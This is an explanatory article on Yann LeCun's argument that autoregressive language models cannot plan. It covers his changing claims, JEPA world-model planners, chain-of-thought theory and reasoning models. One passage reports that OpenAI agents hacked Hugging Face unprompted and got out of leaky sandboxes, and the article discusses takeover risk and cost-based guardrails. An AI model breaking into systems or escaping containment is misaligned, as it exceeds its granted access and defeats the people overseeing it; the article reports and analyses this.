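# Yann LeCun's claim that autoregressive language models are System 1 only and cannot plan

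## What LeCun claims, and how the claim has changed since 2022

Yann LeCun, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, argues that the large language models (LLMs) behind today's chatbots react instead of deliberating. He says they cannot plan because they perform a fixed number of computational steps for each piece of text and never predict the results of different actions to find a way to reach a goal.

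LeCun is an AI insider who built the convolutional neural network, the design behind much of modern image recognition, in the late 1980s. He also spent about 12 years as chief AI scientist at Meta, which makes its own LLMs. His wording has changed considerably since 2022, and some versions of the claim differ so much that evidence against one does not count against another.

### Tokens, forward passes and the two systems

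An LLM works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given some text, the network assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A program picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. Engineers call this loop autoregressive generation because the model's output becomes part of its next input. If a user types "The capital of France is", the first run will probably yield "Paris", and the second run will then start from "The capital of France is Paris".

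A forward pass is one run of the network from input to output. The input goes through a fixed number of layers, each transforming the output of the one before, and the pass ends with a set of probabilities for the next token. A hard question goes through as many layers per pass as an easy one. But a 500-token answer takes 500 forward passes, and each pass can use the text that earlier passes produced. Much of the argument about LeCun's claim depends on whether "the model" means a single pass or the whole series of passes.

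"System 1" and "System 2" are the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's names for two kinds of human thinking. System 1 is fast and automatic, as when someone reads a word on a road sign. System 2 is slow and takes effort, as when someone multiplies 17 by 24 without paper. Kahneman was describing people, so applying the terms to a machine requires deciding what counts as effort in a machine. LeCun counts search as effort. In his view, a machine does System 2 thinking when it tries out possible actions on an internal model of the world and keeps the ones that turn out best.

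### The wording, 2022 to 2026

Discussions of the claim usually start with *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022), a position paper released in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT. It sketches an artificial agent that can act in two ways. In "Mode-1", the agent goes straight from perception to action with one pass through a trained network. In "Mode-2", it simulates the results of several possible actions and compares them before acting. LeCun says he chose the names by analogy with Kahneman's System 1 and System 2.

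Mode-1 and Mode-2 are both parts of the agent LeCun wants to build. He presents Mode-1 as useful, since a skill that the agent has worked out slowly can become a quick habit. When he turns to LLMs near the end, under the heading "Scaling is not enough", he does not use the terms Mode-1 and Mode-2 or System 1 and System 2. His complaint there has two parts.

The first half concerns data. An LLM handles uncertainty by scoring every token in a finite list, which works for text. Nobody can list all the possible next frames of a video, so LeCun thinks the method fails for video and other continuous signals.

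The second half concerns reasoning. LeCun says current models are capable of only "very limited forms" of it because they have no abstract latent variables. A latent variable is a quantity that the system cannot observe and has to infer. In his example, a car is coming to a fork in the road, and its position in a few seconds depends on a variable that stands for left or right. A planner can treat its own possible actions in the same way, trying different values and comparing the outcomes. According to LeCun, a model without such variables has nothing to vary, so it cannot search for a good course of action. He adds that giving such a model a goal on the fly is "essentially impossible". Since people can type instructions into a chatbot, this makes sense only if "goal" has the same meaning as elsewhere in the paper, a cost that the system works to minimise while it runs.

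LeCun's tone was harsher by March 2024. In *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, LeCun (2024) said that LLMs take a constant number of computational steps between input and output, and that they "do not really plan". He listed reasoning, planning and math among the things LLMs are not good for, but said they are good for writing assistance and help with code. He mentioned System 2 as something AI still lacks. Yet a few slides after denying that LLMs really plan, he credited them with "limited planning, limited reasoning". Perhaps he meant the same thing both times and put it more politely once, but a system with limited planning can still plan to some extent, so the two phrases imply different experimental results.

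Eighteen months later, in *SSL, JEPA, World Models and the Future of AI*, a seminar at New York University, LeCun (2025) conceded more. He granted that AI systems do math problems and prove theorems, though he had earlier listed math among their weaknesses. He also tightened his definition of System 2. He argued that passing a signal forward through layers is "insufficient" for complex inference, which requires optimisation, a search for the output that scores best on some objective. This kind of inference, he said, "is 'System 2'".

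That last step is questionable. LeCun supports it by saying that every computational problem can be reduced to optimisation. That may well be true, but it doesn't follow that a machine has to run an optimiser to solve the problem. Multiplying 17 by 24 can be posed as a search for the number with the smallest error, yet a pocket calculator gets the answer without searching. If System 2 is defined as optimisation, an LLM falls outside it however hard the problems it solves, so calling it "System 1 only" no longer predicts how well it will perform.

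LeCun (2026) made the System 1 label explicit in *World Models*, an April 2026 lecture at Brown University. He described two ways to build an agentic system, meaning software that takes actions instead of only answering questions. The System 1 way maps a situation directly to an action, with "no reasoning" and no way to predict what the action will do. He said this is how agents based on LLMs work "(or don't work)". The System 2 way uses a world model, a learned predictor of an action's results, and searches for actions that complete the task.

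LeCun opens the same lecture by asking why AI can write code, pass the bar exam and win at the International Mathematical Olympiad, yet cannot clear a dinner table. The two slides are hard to reconcile. The olympiad sets new problems every year, and it would be more surprising for a system to win there with no reasoning at all than by reasoning in some way LeCun doesn't count. He also asks why AI systems can't solve problems the first time they see them, which is more or less what an olympiad tests.

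Since then he has mostly emphasized LLMs' limits in dealing with the physical world. At the RAISE Summit in Paris in July 2026, he allowed that LLMs handle sequences of symbols well (Dina 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*), but called them "completely useless, essentially" for video or industrial sensors (French Tech Journal, *LeCun at RAISE*). He made the same contrast in Seoul in October, saying that LLMs lack a reliable understanding of physical cause and effect, and that robots still struggle with chores a 10-year-old can do untrained (Jo 2026, *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI's shift to physical world*). Researchers call this pattern Moravec's paradox: what people find easy is often hard for machines, and vice versa.

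The 2022 paper already covered the physical world, so this is a change of emphasis more than a new argument. LeCun's comparison of the data taken in by children and LLMs has also become weaker support for his claim. At Harvard he estimated that a four-year-old has taken in 50 times more data through the eyes than an LLM gets from its training text. At Brown his two estimates were close, at 1.1 × 10¹⁴ bytes for the child and 0.9 × 10¹⁴ for the LLM. Training sets had grown in between, and LeCun had also cut his estimate of what each optic nerve fibre carries from about 10 bytes a second to 1. He has lost most of the argument from quantity, though he can still argue that video contains information that text leaves out.

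### Four claims under one name

These documents contain at least four different claims:

- (a) A single forward pass does not deliberate.
- (b) No system built on an LLM plans.
- (c) LLMs plan, but inefficiently or unreliably.
- (d) LLMs cannot plan in the continuous physical world.

The single-pass claim (a) is the best documented of the four. LeCun made it at Harvard, where he referred to a constant number of steps, and at New York University, where he pointed out that the predictor has a fixed number of layers. It is also the most modest claim, because someone could accept it and still think that a few thousand passes in a row, each building on the last, amount to deliberation.

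Claim (b) rules out that possibility, and it is the claim people usually mean when they quote LeCun. Its clearest source is the Brown lecture, where he speaks of whole agentic systems. His flat statement in the Harvard lecture that LLMs "do not really plan" also suggests claim (b), but there he is discussing the LLM itself, not everything an engineer might build around it. A single LLM-based system that chooses its actions by comparing their predicted results would refute claim (b).

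Claim (c) contradicts (b), and LeCun has said things that support both. The "limited planning" in the Harvard slides and the "very limited forms" of reasoning in the 2022 paper both fit (c). He doesn't say whether "limited" means rare, error-prone or compute-intensive, so a test of (c) has to cover all three.

Claim (d) rests on the part of the 2022 argument about data and on nearly everything LeCun said in public in the second half of 2026. It could be true even if an LLM planned very well in mathematics or software. But even in Seoul, LeCun did not limit himself entirely to (d). *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (Nam, 2026) quotes him asking for the ability to predict consequences in any system that "acts in the real world or the digital world". Software agents act in the digital world, so his statement still includes (b).

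Across these four statements, LeCun has conceded more and more about what LLMs achieve, but he has not steadily retreated. He made his most sweeping claim about how they work in 2026, in the same hour as his largest concession.

### What LeCun concludes from it

LeCun's last recommendation to fellow scientists in the Brown lecture, written in capitals, is not to work on LLMs if they are interested in human-level AI. According to Brown University (2026), he also said in the lecture that the industry has bet hundreds of billions on LLMs reaching human-level intelligence, an idea he called "complete BS".

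LeCun acted on this advice himself in November 2025, when he told Mark Zuckerberg that he was leaving Meta. He then founded Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs. Smith (2025) reported that within a month the company was in funding talks at a valuation of roughly $3.5 billion, and Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) puts its funding at $1.03 billion. AMI Labs builds world models using LeCun's joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts an abstract summary of the future instead of every detail. The intended customers include manufacturers, airlines and hospitals, whose data comes more from instruments than from text. LeCun gives the example of an Airbus A380 with 25,000 sensors.

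LeCun now has a financial interest in the claim, and the slide labels LLM agents System 1 and AMI Labs' own agents System 2. The slide therefore needs careful reading, but his interest is a weak reason to dismiss the argument, since he was already making it when his employer had a strong interest in LLMs succeeding.

LeCun also thinks fears about current AI are exaggerated. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), he said he isn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. According to a Korean-language report, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026), he said in Seoul that an AI takeover is science fiction and that present systems are not smart enough to control people. He also said there that, outside mathematics and software, these systems replay knowledge humans have already gathered.

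LeCun seems to reason that a system that can't predict the effects of its actions can't take control from people, because that would require a long series of actions chosen to have particular effects despite resistance. He also has reasons not to worry that don't depend on planning. He expects AI to improve gradually in many fields, with no sudden leap, and he believes that developers can fine-tune LLMs (adjust them with further training) so that they don't give dangerous answers. This last belief is surprising because at Harvard in 2024 he had said that LLMs "are not controllable" and that nobody could fix this without a major redesign.

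The inference also has a weakness, because a system that can't foresee consequences may be incapable of a takeover and still do a lot of damage. At the Seoul event, Nam reports, LeCun himself asked how anyone could make sure that such a system will act safely.

In July 2026, for instance, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without anyone directing the attack. LeCun told Forlini that he had "zero concerns" about such incidents. He said the agents did what people had asked of them, and the sandboxes meant to contain them were leaky and badly designed. This argument is about containment and would apply equally to agents that plan. To argue that the agents' limits make them safe, LeCun would need claim (b), that no LLM-based system plans anywhere. Claim (d) would not be enough, because break-ins like this happen in software, where he now grants that LLMs are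 strong.

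## What LeCun means by planning: optimisation over a world model

When LeCun says that LLMs cannot plan, he is comparing them with a particular procedure. He took most of it from control engineering, which has used versions of it since the 1950s. In the 2022 paper, he presents his contribution as a way of combining ideas and does not claim to have been the first to propose any of them.

### Mode-1 and Mode-2, step by step

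Both modes start with perception. An encoder turns the sensor readings into s, a list of numbers describing the current state of the world. In Mode-1, a trained network called a policy then produces the action directly:

a = A(s)

The policy can be large and can look things up in memory.

Mode-2 also needs the world model, Pred, and a cost module, C, which takes a state and returns one number that is high when the state is bad. The agent then goes through these steps:

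1. It perceives the current state, s[0].
2. It proposes a sequence of actions, a[0], a[1] and so on, up to some horizon.
3. It simulates the sequence by applying s[t+1] = Pred(s[t], a[t]) repeatedly, so that each predicted state is the starting point for the next.
4. It adds up the costs C(s[t]) of all the predicted states.
5. It changes the actions to lower the total, and repeats steps 3 to 5 until it has a cheap sequence.
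6. It carries out the first action (or the first few), looks at the world again and starts over.

LeCun prefers to use gradients for step 5. If every part is a differentiable network, the agent can calculate how a small change in each action would change the total cost, and adjust all the actions at once. This is the same calculus used to train neural networks, except that the weights stay fixed and the actions change. Where the actions are discrete or the cost jumps suddenly, he would use other methods, such as tree search.

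Engineers call this loop model-predictive control (MPC). Step 6 limits errors because the agent acts on only the start of each plan before looking again. In classical MPC an engineer writes down the model and the cost, but LeCun's agent learns the model and part of the cost. The learned part of the cost, which he calls the critic, estimates costs beyond the horizon, so the agent doesn't have to simulate that far ahead.

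Here is a small example. A robot stands at 0 on a line and must be at 4 after two moves of 1, 2 or 3 units each. Landing on 3 costs 10, and finishing away from 4 costs 1 per unit of distance. A policy that always moves as near the goal as it can will pick 3, pay 10, and then step to 4. A planner can compare all nine sequences, whose total costs are:

| | Second move 1 | Second move 2 | Second move 3 |
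|---|---|---|---|
| First move 1 | 2 | 11 | 0 |
| First move 2 | 11 | 0 | 1 |
| First move 3 | 10 | 11 | 12 |

Two sequences cost nothing, (1,3) and (2,2). Both start with a move that looks worse than 3 to anyone judging by distance alone.

The best argument for Mode-2 is that it can adapt to a new task without retraining. If the penalty moves from 3 to 2, the planner needs only the new cost to find (1,3) or (3,1). A world model can also spare an agent dangerous experiments. LeCun's example is a self-driving car, which may need thousands of trials of reinforcement learning to discover that taking a bend too fast ends badly. A person who knows roughly how heavy objects move can predict that the car will skid. LeCun also thinks it is easier to write down an objective than a complete behaviour, and that an agent with an objective copes better when conditions change.

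### Amortised inference

Mode-2 is slow, and LeCun's agent has only one world model, so it can plan only one complex task at a time. His remedy is amortised inference, in which the agent solves a task many times by planning and then trains a policy to reproduce the planner's choices. After training, one pass through the policy gives a good action without the slow search. The policy can also supply a first guess for the planner to improve.

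The toy robot could learn a policy this way. If the planner had always chosen (2,2), the policy would learn to move 2 from position 0 and 2 again from position 2. It would avoid 3 every time without simulating anything. Its moves would match the planner's, so someone watching couldn't tell from the robot's good behaviour alone which mode produced it.

Moving the penalty to 2 would distinguish them, since this policy would run into it. But a policy that had trained on many positions of the penalty, and could perceive where it was, might pass that test too. To show that a policy isn't planning, a test has to differ from what the policy has already practised. Such a test is hard to design for an LLM because its training text contains the results of so much human planning.

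### JEPA: predicting a summary of the future

All of this depends on Pred. LeCun wrote in 2022 that designing and training world models was arguably the main obstacle to progress in AI for decades to come. The obvious approach, training a network on video to predict the next frames, requires it to predict details such as how every leaf on a tree will move in the wind. Nobody can predict that, and a robot crossing the garden doesn't need to know it.

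JEPA avoids having to predict details such as leaves. One encoder turns the present observation, x, into a representation, and a second encoder, which may be a copy of the first, does the same for the future observation, y. A predictor then estimates the second representation from the first. For planning, it also receives the action. Training reduces the gap between the predicted representation and the actual one. The system never has to generate y itself, so the encoders can leave out details that can't be predicted.

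The encoders can also leave out everything. If they map every input to the same list of numbers, the predictor is always right but the representation is useless. Researchers call this collapse, and there are several ways to prevent it. *DINO-WM* (2024), an early planner of this type, keeps a ready-made image encoder frozen so that further training can't make it collapse. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, trained their encoder against a slowly updated copy of itself. This works in practice, though there is little theory to explain why.

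Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, used a simpler method with only two terms in the training loss:

loss = (prediction error)² + λ × SIGReg

SIGReg penalises representations that don't follow a normal distribution. It projects a batch of them onto 1,024 random directions and measures how far the values along each direction are from normal. A collapsed batch gives a single spike in every direction, so its penalty is high. The penalty's weight, λ, is the only setting that needs much tuning, compared with six in the closest earlier method.

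In *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) proved that in a certain class of worlds, a JEPA-style encoder trained with SIGReg recovers the true hidden variables, up to a rotation. They also proved that planning with the recovered variables then gives the same plans as planning with the true ones, as long as rotation doesn't affect the costs. The guarantee requires the hidden variables to be independent and Gaussian, and they proved that no other distribution in the wider class they consider provides it. The theorem therefore doesn't cover much of what a robot has to deal with, such as whether its gripper is holding a cup, which is a yes-or-no variable.

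### What the single-level planners can do

V-JEPA 2 is the best-known test on real robots. Assran and colleagues trained an encoder on more than a million hours of internet video, then a predictor on under 62 hours of video from a robot arm. They ran the model on arms in two laboratories that weren't in the training data. The user gives the system a photograph of the goal, and the cost function is the distance between the predicted representation and the photograph's.

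The planner finds actions with the cross-entropy method, which samples many random action sequences, keeps the best few, samples again around those and repeats. In three tests of reaching for a point in space, the arm got within 4 centimetres. V-JEPA 2 succeeded more often at grasping and moving objects than Octo, a policy that maps images directly to movements.

The team also tried planning with Cosmos, a model that generates video, and the comparison supports LeCun's view that predicting pixels is wasteful. Cosmos took four minutes to choose each action, while V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds, considered ten times as many samples and handled objects better. Still, 16 seconds is a long time for one small movement. The team allowed 18 movements for picking up an object and placing it elsewhere, or nearly five minutes of planning. They also supplied two extra photographs of the intermediate stages,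 so people had already done part of the planning.

LeWorldModel completes a plan in under a second, up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM. It has 15 million parameters and trains in a few hours on one graphics processor. Maes and colleagues tested it in four simulated environments. In Push-T, where the agent pushes a T-shaped block into position, its success rate was 18% higher than that of PLDM, the earlier JEPA that also learned its encoder from scratch. But it did worse than both PLDM and DINO-WM in the simplest environment, which has just two rooms. The team suspects that SIGReg works poorly when the environment has too little variety to fill out a bell curve. They also say that planning is still restricted to short horizons.

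The trade-off between speed and accuracy can be tight in driving. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AD-E2E-JEPA*, found that existing JEPA planners either took more than a minute per scene or were fast and inaccurate. Their own planner scores 256 ready-made trajectories in 0.8 seconds. With goals about 20 metres away, it ended up 4.0 metres off on average, or 2.8 metres when it could choose from 8,192 trajectories. The goal in each test was the image that the car's camera recorded a little later. A car driving live doesn't have that image in advance, so the planner would need a different kind of goal before it could be used on the road.

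### From New York to Paris

Someone in a New York office who wants to be in Paris tomorrow faces a ten-hour trip, which involves 36,000 decisions even at one per second. The toy robot had nine sequences to compare for two moves. For ten moves it would have 59,049, and each further move triples the number. Small prediction errors also accumulate with each move.

People instead plan trips at several levels of detail. They first decide to get to the airport and catch a plane. Getting to the airport means finding a taxi, which means going down to the street, which means standing up. Each level of the plan covers a shorter time in more detail than the one above it, and people don't work out how to stand up until it is time to do so.

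LeCun describes a commute to work in the same way, and he proposes a stack of JEPAs to plan like this. The upper levels predict further ahead using more abstract representations. The top level searches for a sequence of high-level "actions", which are conditions for the level below to satisfy, like being at the airport by six. The lower level uses each condition as its cost function and searches for actions that meet it. In 2022 this design was a diagram, and the first open question LeCun listed was whether anyone could build and train it.

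Working versions appeared in 2026. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) reports what happened when researchers added a second, slower level to existing planners. The upper level works out a coarse route to the goal, and the first state it predicts along that route becomes the lower level's target. The success rates were:

| Task | One level | Two levels |
|---|---|---|
| Real robot arm: pick up and place a cup (V-JEPA 2) | 0% | 70% |
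| Real robot arm: pick up and place a box (V-JEPA 2) | 0% | 60% |
| Real robot arm: open or close a drawer (V-JEPA 2) | 30% | 70% |
| Push-T, goal 25 steps away (DINO-WM) | 84% | 89% |
| Push-T, goal 50 steps away (DINO-WM) | 55% | 78% |
| Push-T, goal 75 steps away (DINO-WM) | 17% | 61% |
| Unseen mazes, longest routes (PLDM) | 44% | 83% |

The zeros come from giving V-JEPA 2 only the final photograph, without the intermediate ones. To move a cup, the arm first has to reach for it and pick it up, which can make the scene look less like the goal. The single-level planner gets stuck at that step, much as the toy policy mistakenly chose 3.

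These large gains are good evidence that planning by optimisation can work on a real robot, but weaker evidence that a robot needs it. The same tests included π0.5-DROID, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements without searching over a world model. It placed the cup in 68% of 50 trials, one success fewer than the planner. The planner did clearly better on the box, by 60% to 36%, and had trained on far less data.

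The two-level planner uses the same representation at both levels. *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026) gives each level its own, as LeCun had proposed. In one test, where a simulated four-legged robot had to cross a maze using camera images, a single-level planner succeeded 18% of the time and a three-level one 73%, with less computation. The upper levels dropped the position of the legs, which changes too fast to predict far ahead, and kept the robot's location in the maze. This makes the cost function more useful, because in the lowest level's representation almost every distant spot looks equally far from the goal, so gradients can't guide the planner towards it.

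More levels don't always help. On Push-T, the three-level system did badly, probably because the recordings were too short to train the top level. Zhang and colleagues also used video of real robots, but only to check how closely the planned movements followed a human operator's. They have not yet let the system control a physical robot.

### Short horizons and missing subgoals

These planners are still far from being able to plan a trip to Paris. The upper level of the two-level robot planner was trained on segments of up to four seconds, and in the Push-T and maze tests every method's success rate fell as goals got farther away. The goals are also nearly always images. Zhang and colleagues list goals in words as future work, whereas LLMs have always accepted them.

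The largest gap in the 2022 design is how the agent finds its subgoals. LeCun assigns this to a module called the configurator, which sets up the rest of the agent for each task. He calls the configurator the "most mysterious" part of the proposal and leaves open how it could learn to break a task into steps.

The 2026 systems mostly avoid the problem rather than solve it. During training, their upper levels learn to predict states at fixed or random intervals, so a subgoal is just a state predicted for some later time. The airport is a good subgoal because planes leave from it, not because it is 40 minutes away. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* lists better ways of discovering subgoals as future work. *FF-JEPA* (2026) instead learns to propose subgoals. It needs unlabelled demonstrations to learn from, but no picture of the goal, and in preliminary tests it did well on long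 Push-T tasks where LeWorldModel failed.

### Guardrails

LeCun thinks planners of this kind would also be safe by design. An LLM trained to behave well may still give a bad answer to an unusual prompt. A Mode-2 agent chooses its actions by minimising a cost. If the cost includes terms that penalise harm to people, the agent should reject harmful plans during its search, including ones the designers never thought of. LeCun would put these terms in a fixed part of the cost module, the intrinsic cost, which neither learning nor outside interference could change.

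The toy robot shows the advantage of this approach. One penalty on 3 ruled out all five sequences that landed there, so nobody had to identify each bad route. But the designer still has to get the cost right, because the search only optimises what the cost includes. If the designer forgets the penalty, the planner will choose (3,1) as readily as (2,2).

The driving planner is a mild real example. Its objective measured only the distance to the goal image. It chose among 256 trajectories and scored 84.1 on a driving benchmark when Zhu and colleagues left the safety terms out of the score, and 67.3 when they included them. The planner had no safety objective, so this isn't evidence against guardrails, but it does show that a planner can plan well without planning safely.

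Even a designer who remembers every hazard has to decide how much each one matters. In the 2022 design, the total cost is a weighted sum of many terms, so a valuable enough goal can outweigh a guardrail. If every route to 4 went through 3, and missing 4 carried a penalty of 20, the robot would go through 3 despite the penalty of 10. The configurator can also adjust the weights on the fixed terms. LeCun warns that too much freedom to do this could make the agent's basic drives hard to control.

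The guardrails also apply to predicted states, so they can't protect anything the representation leaves out. In one of Zhang and colleagues' simulations, a second object moves around the rooms and sometimes jumps to a new place. The upper levels kept little information about its position because they couldn't predict it. If that object were a person, a guardrail at those levels would have little information about where the person was, though one at the lowest level might still work.

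LeCun suggests giving robots a term in their intrinsic cost that makes human pain unpleasant to them, but he doesn't say how to compute it from a list of learned numbers. If the designers got that term wrong, making the intrinsic cost unchangeable would also prevent the mistake from being corrected.

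## Fixed computation and accumulating errors: two objections and the answer from reasoning models

LeCun argues that an LLM can't do anything like Mode-2 planning because it does the same amount of computation for every token, however hard the question, and because its small errors compound until a long answer is almost certain to be wrong. He was making both arguments before the arrival of reasoning models, which are LLMs that have learned to write a long chain of thought (intermediate working in ordinary text) before they answer. OpenAI released the first well-known one, o1, in September 2024.

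### The same number of layers for every question

LeCun explained the first argument most fully in an early 2024 podcast interview with Lex Fridman. In the passages collected in *Highlights from Lex Fridman’s interview of Yann LeCun*, he says that the amount of computation an answer gets is the size of the network multiplied by the number of tokens. He contrasts this with people, who spend longer on harder problems.

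This is nearly right. The number of layers is fixed, but the work inside each layer grows with the length of the text, because attention lets each token draw on the tokens before it. The 10,000th token has about a hundred times as many earlier tokens to draw on as the 100th. But the network makes these comparisons in parallel, so the number of sequential steps in a forward pass stays fixed.

Suppose someone lines up five cups and reads out a list of ways to shuffle them. A person can find where the cups end up by following the shuffles one at a time. A network can save time by merging neighbouring shuffles in pairs, then merging the results in pairs, and so on, which takes ten rounds for about 1,000 shuffles. But the number of rounds still grows with the length of the list, while the network has a fixed number of layers.

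Theorists describe the limits of a single pass using TC⁰, the class of problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers of simple gates, however long the input. Each gate can take any number of inputs, and some gates can output the majority value of their inputs. The number of gates can grow no faster than some fixed power of the input length.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, start from earlier proofs that transformers, the networks behind nearly all LLMs, can solve only problems in TC⁰ if they answer straight away. Most theorists think the cup problem lies outside TC⁰, but nobody has proved it. Nobody has even ruled out that TC⁰ contains every problem a computer can solve in polynomial time, as Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) note in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*.

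A model that can write intermediate tokens is more powerful. Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much more, for an input of n tokens:

| Tokens written before the answer | Problems the model can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Few more, if any |
| About n | Every problem that needs only a fixed amount of memory, such as the cups |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly those that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

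Their proof uses the generated text as memory. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, moves along a tape and reads and writes one symbol at a time. The transformer writes one token for each of the machine's steps, recording the symbol written and the direction of the move. To find the symbol at the machine's current position, the transformer adds up the past moves to get that position, uses attention to find the last time the machine was there, and reads off the symbol from that step.

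Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, proved a similar result for circuits, showing that a transformer of fixed depth can do the work of any circuit with T gates if it generates T intermediate tokens. They also trained small transformers on tasks that theorists think are serial, including rearranging five objects and repeatedly squaring a number. Without a chain of thought, the models needed a great many layers or failed, but with one they succeeded once they had more than a few layers.

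The theory supports claim (a), that a single pass doesn't deliberate, but it also shows that claim (b), that no system built on an LLM plans, doesn't follow from (a). LeCun partly concedes this in the interview, since by his own calculation a model uses more computation when it writes more.

The theorems describe what a transformer could do with the right weights, but training may not find those weights. Kolaitis and Sengupta say a central challenge is to relate the theory to the behaviour of trained models. A polynomial number of tokens can also be enormous, and Merrill and Sabharwal think running so many passes of a large model is probably intractable in practice. Many planning problems are probably too hard for polynomial time, but that limits LeCun's planner as much as it limits an LLM.

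### How reasoning models use more computation

To make a reasoning model, developers usually take an ordinary LLM and add reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model writes many attempts at each problem, and a program scores them, for instance by comparing the final answer with the known solution or by running the code. Training then changes the weights to make the tokens in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely, and the cycle repeats. LeCun describes much the same process in *Learning Abstractions*, a conversation with the Google executive James Manyika (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), and says the system can rate itself when the outputs are programs or mathematical proofs.

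The model can learn to reason without being shown how. If it gets more right answers by splitting a problem into parts, checking a result or going back to try another method, training makes it do so more often. It also tends to write more on harder problems, so the amount of computation depends on the question, which LeCun had said autoregressive models lacked.

Another way to use more test-time compute (computation done while answering) is to sample many answers and take the most common one, or have a checker choose. If a model solves a problem on 20% of its attempts, the chance that at least one of 16 independent attempts is right is 1 − 0.8¹⁶, or about 97%. The difficulty is then recognising which answer is right.

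The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that its R1-Zero model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during reinforcement learning. Taking the most common of 64 answers to each problem raised the score to 86.7% without more training.

Extra computation helps more on some tasks than others. OpenAI's researchers told Sequoia Capital that o1 wasn't better than earlier models at every task. LeCun told Gamble, in *AI for the Real World*, that LLMs work well for programming and mathematics because reasoning in those fields largely consists of manipulating symbols. In Seoul he gave the similar reason that both fields involve predictable sequences, according to IT之家's *AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026).

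Another possible explanation is that answers in these fields are easy to check, which gives reinforcement learning a clear signal. The two explanations lead to different predictions. If the second is right, the same training should also work in other fields where a test or a good simulator can score the result, including some parts of engineering.

### Errors that multiply

LeCun's second objection is a formula. Suppose each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability:

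P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If e is 0.01, the answer has a 37% chance of being correct at 100 tokens and a 0.004% chance at 1,000. In the Harvard lecture, LeCun used this formula to argue that autoregressive LLMs are "doomed". At New York University the next year, he added "assuming independence of errors". He had already told Fridman that this was "a very strong assumption".

Reasoning models often write 10,000 tokens or more on a hard problem. If the formula held, a model would need an e of about 0.007% to be right half the time at 10,000 tokens. Reasoning models do solve hard problems, so either e is tiny or the formula doesn't describe them, and probably both are true to some extent.

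Most tokens can't ruin an answer. A proof is just as good with "so" as with "therefore". LeCun's definition of e already allows for this, since it counts only tokens that take the answer out of the set of correct answers. But the number of risky decisions then matters more than the number of tokens, so a wordier answer isn't necessarily more likely to be wrong.

The other assumptions matter more. The table shows what happens if we change them while keeping the initial risk at 1% per token, averaged over all questions:

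| Assumption | Correct at 100 tokens | Correct at 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Errors are independent and permanent | 37% | 0.004% |
| Errors are permanent, but half the questions carry no risk and the other half carry 2% per token | 57% | 50% |
| After an error, each further token has a 10% chance of repairing it | 91% | 91% |

The most serious flaw in LeCun's argument is the assumption that errors are permanent. His slide shows the correct answers as one part of a tree of all possible texts, and a text that leaves this part can never return. That is true if a correct answer must contain no mistakes. But a model can write in its chain of thought that 17 × 24 is 398, check the multiplication, and still reach the right answer by changing the result to 408.

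A checker has a similar effect. If each of 20 steps has a 5% chance of error, all 20 will be right 36% of the time. If a checker catches 90% of wrong steps and never rejects a right one, and the model redoes every rejected step, each accepted step is right with probability 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.05 × 0.1), or 99.5%. All 20 are then right 90% of the time. This takes about one extra attempt on average over the 20 steps.

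The checker slows the decline in the success rate but doesn't stop it. Over 1,000 steps, the rate would still fall to about 0.5%. If the checker caught only half of the errors, the success rate for 20 steps would be 59%. A model that checks its own work may catch no more than half, because whatever caused a mistake may also cause the model to miss it.

A better version of LeCun's objection doesn't need the formula. A model trained only to imitate good text gets few examples of mistakes like its own, so it may not learn to recover from them. Reinforcement learning helps because the model trains on its own attempts, including the bad ones. LeCun's fallback, which he gave to both Fridman and Manyika, is that training can cover common questions, but there will always be a long tail of unusual ones where the system produces nonsense. That may be true, but it is a prediction about how well training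 generalises, which arithmetic about token errors can't establish.

LeCun's own planners also accumulate errors, which they limit by taking a new observation after the first action or so of each plan. An LLM agent does something similar when it runs its code, reads the error message and corrects the mistake.

### LeCun's reply to reasoning models

In the Fridman interview, LeCun predicted that many dialogue systems would learn to plan their answers over the next few years, but that their blueprint would be "extremely different" from that of autoregressive LLMs. Systems that reason at length before answering appeared within months, but their blueprint was much the same. R1 and similar models still produce one token at a time, and the main change was in how developers trained them.

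LeCun has since answered partly by narrowing what he means by an LLM. "There's no search in a pure LLM," he told Manyika. In some systems, which he said are "no longer pure LLMs", the LLM produces many candidate sequences, and a second network rates them and picks the best. LeCun agreed when Manyika called this a form of search.

That is a large concession, because these systems are still built on LLMs, and claim (b) covers them. LeCun had also told Fridman that a reward model, a network that predicts how highly people would rate an answer, is "very similar" to the objective he wants to use for planning. A system that samples 100 answers and keeps the one with the highest predicted rating is therefore crudely optimising an objective while it runs. The planner in V-JEPA 2 also samples candidates and keeps the best ones.

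His account leaves out the case where one model writes a single long chain, proposing a method, criticising it and trying another, with no second network to rate it. LeCun's answer is that chain of thought is, as he told Gamble, "a very, very inefficient way of coercing autoregressive prediction systems to basically approach reasoning". He would prefer a system that searches a space of abstract thoughts and turns the result into text only at the end.

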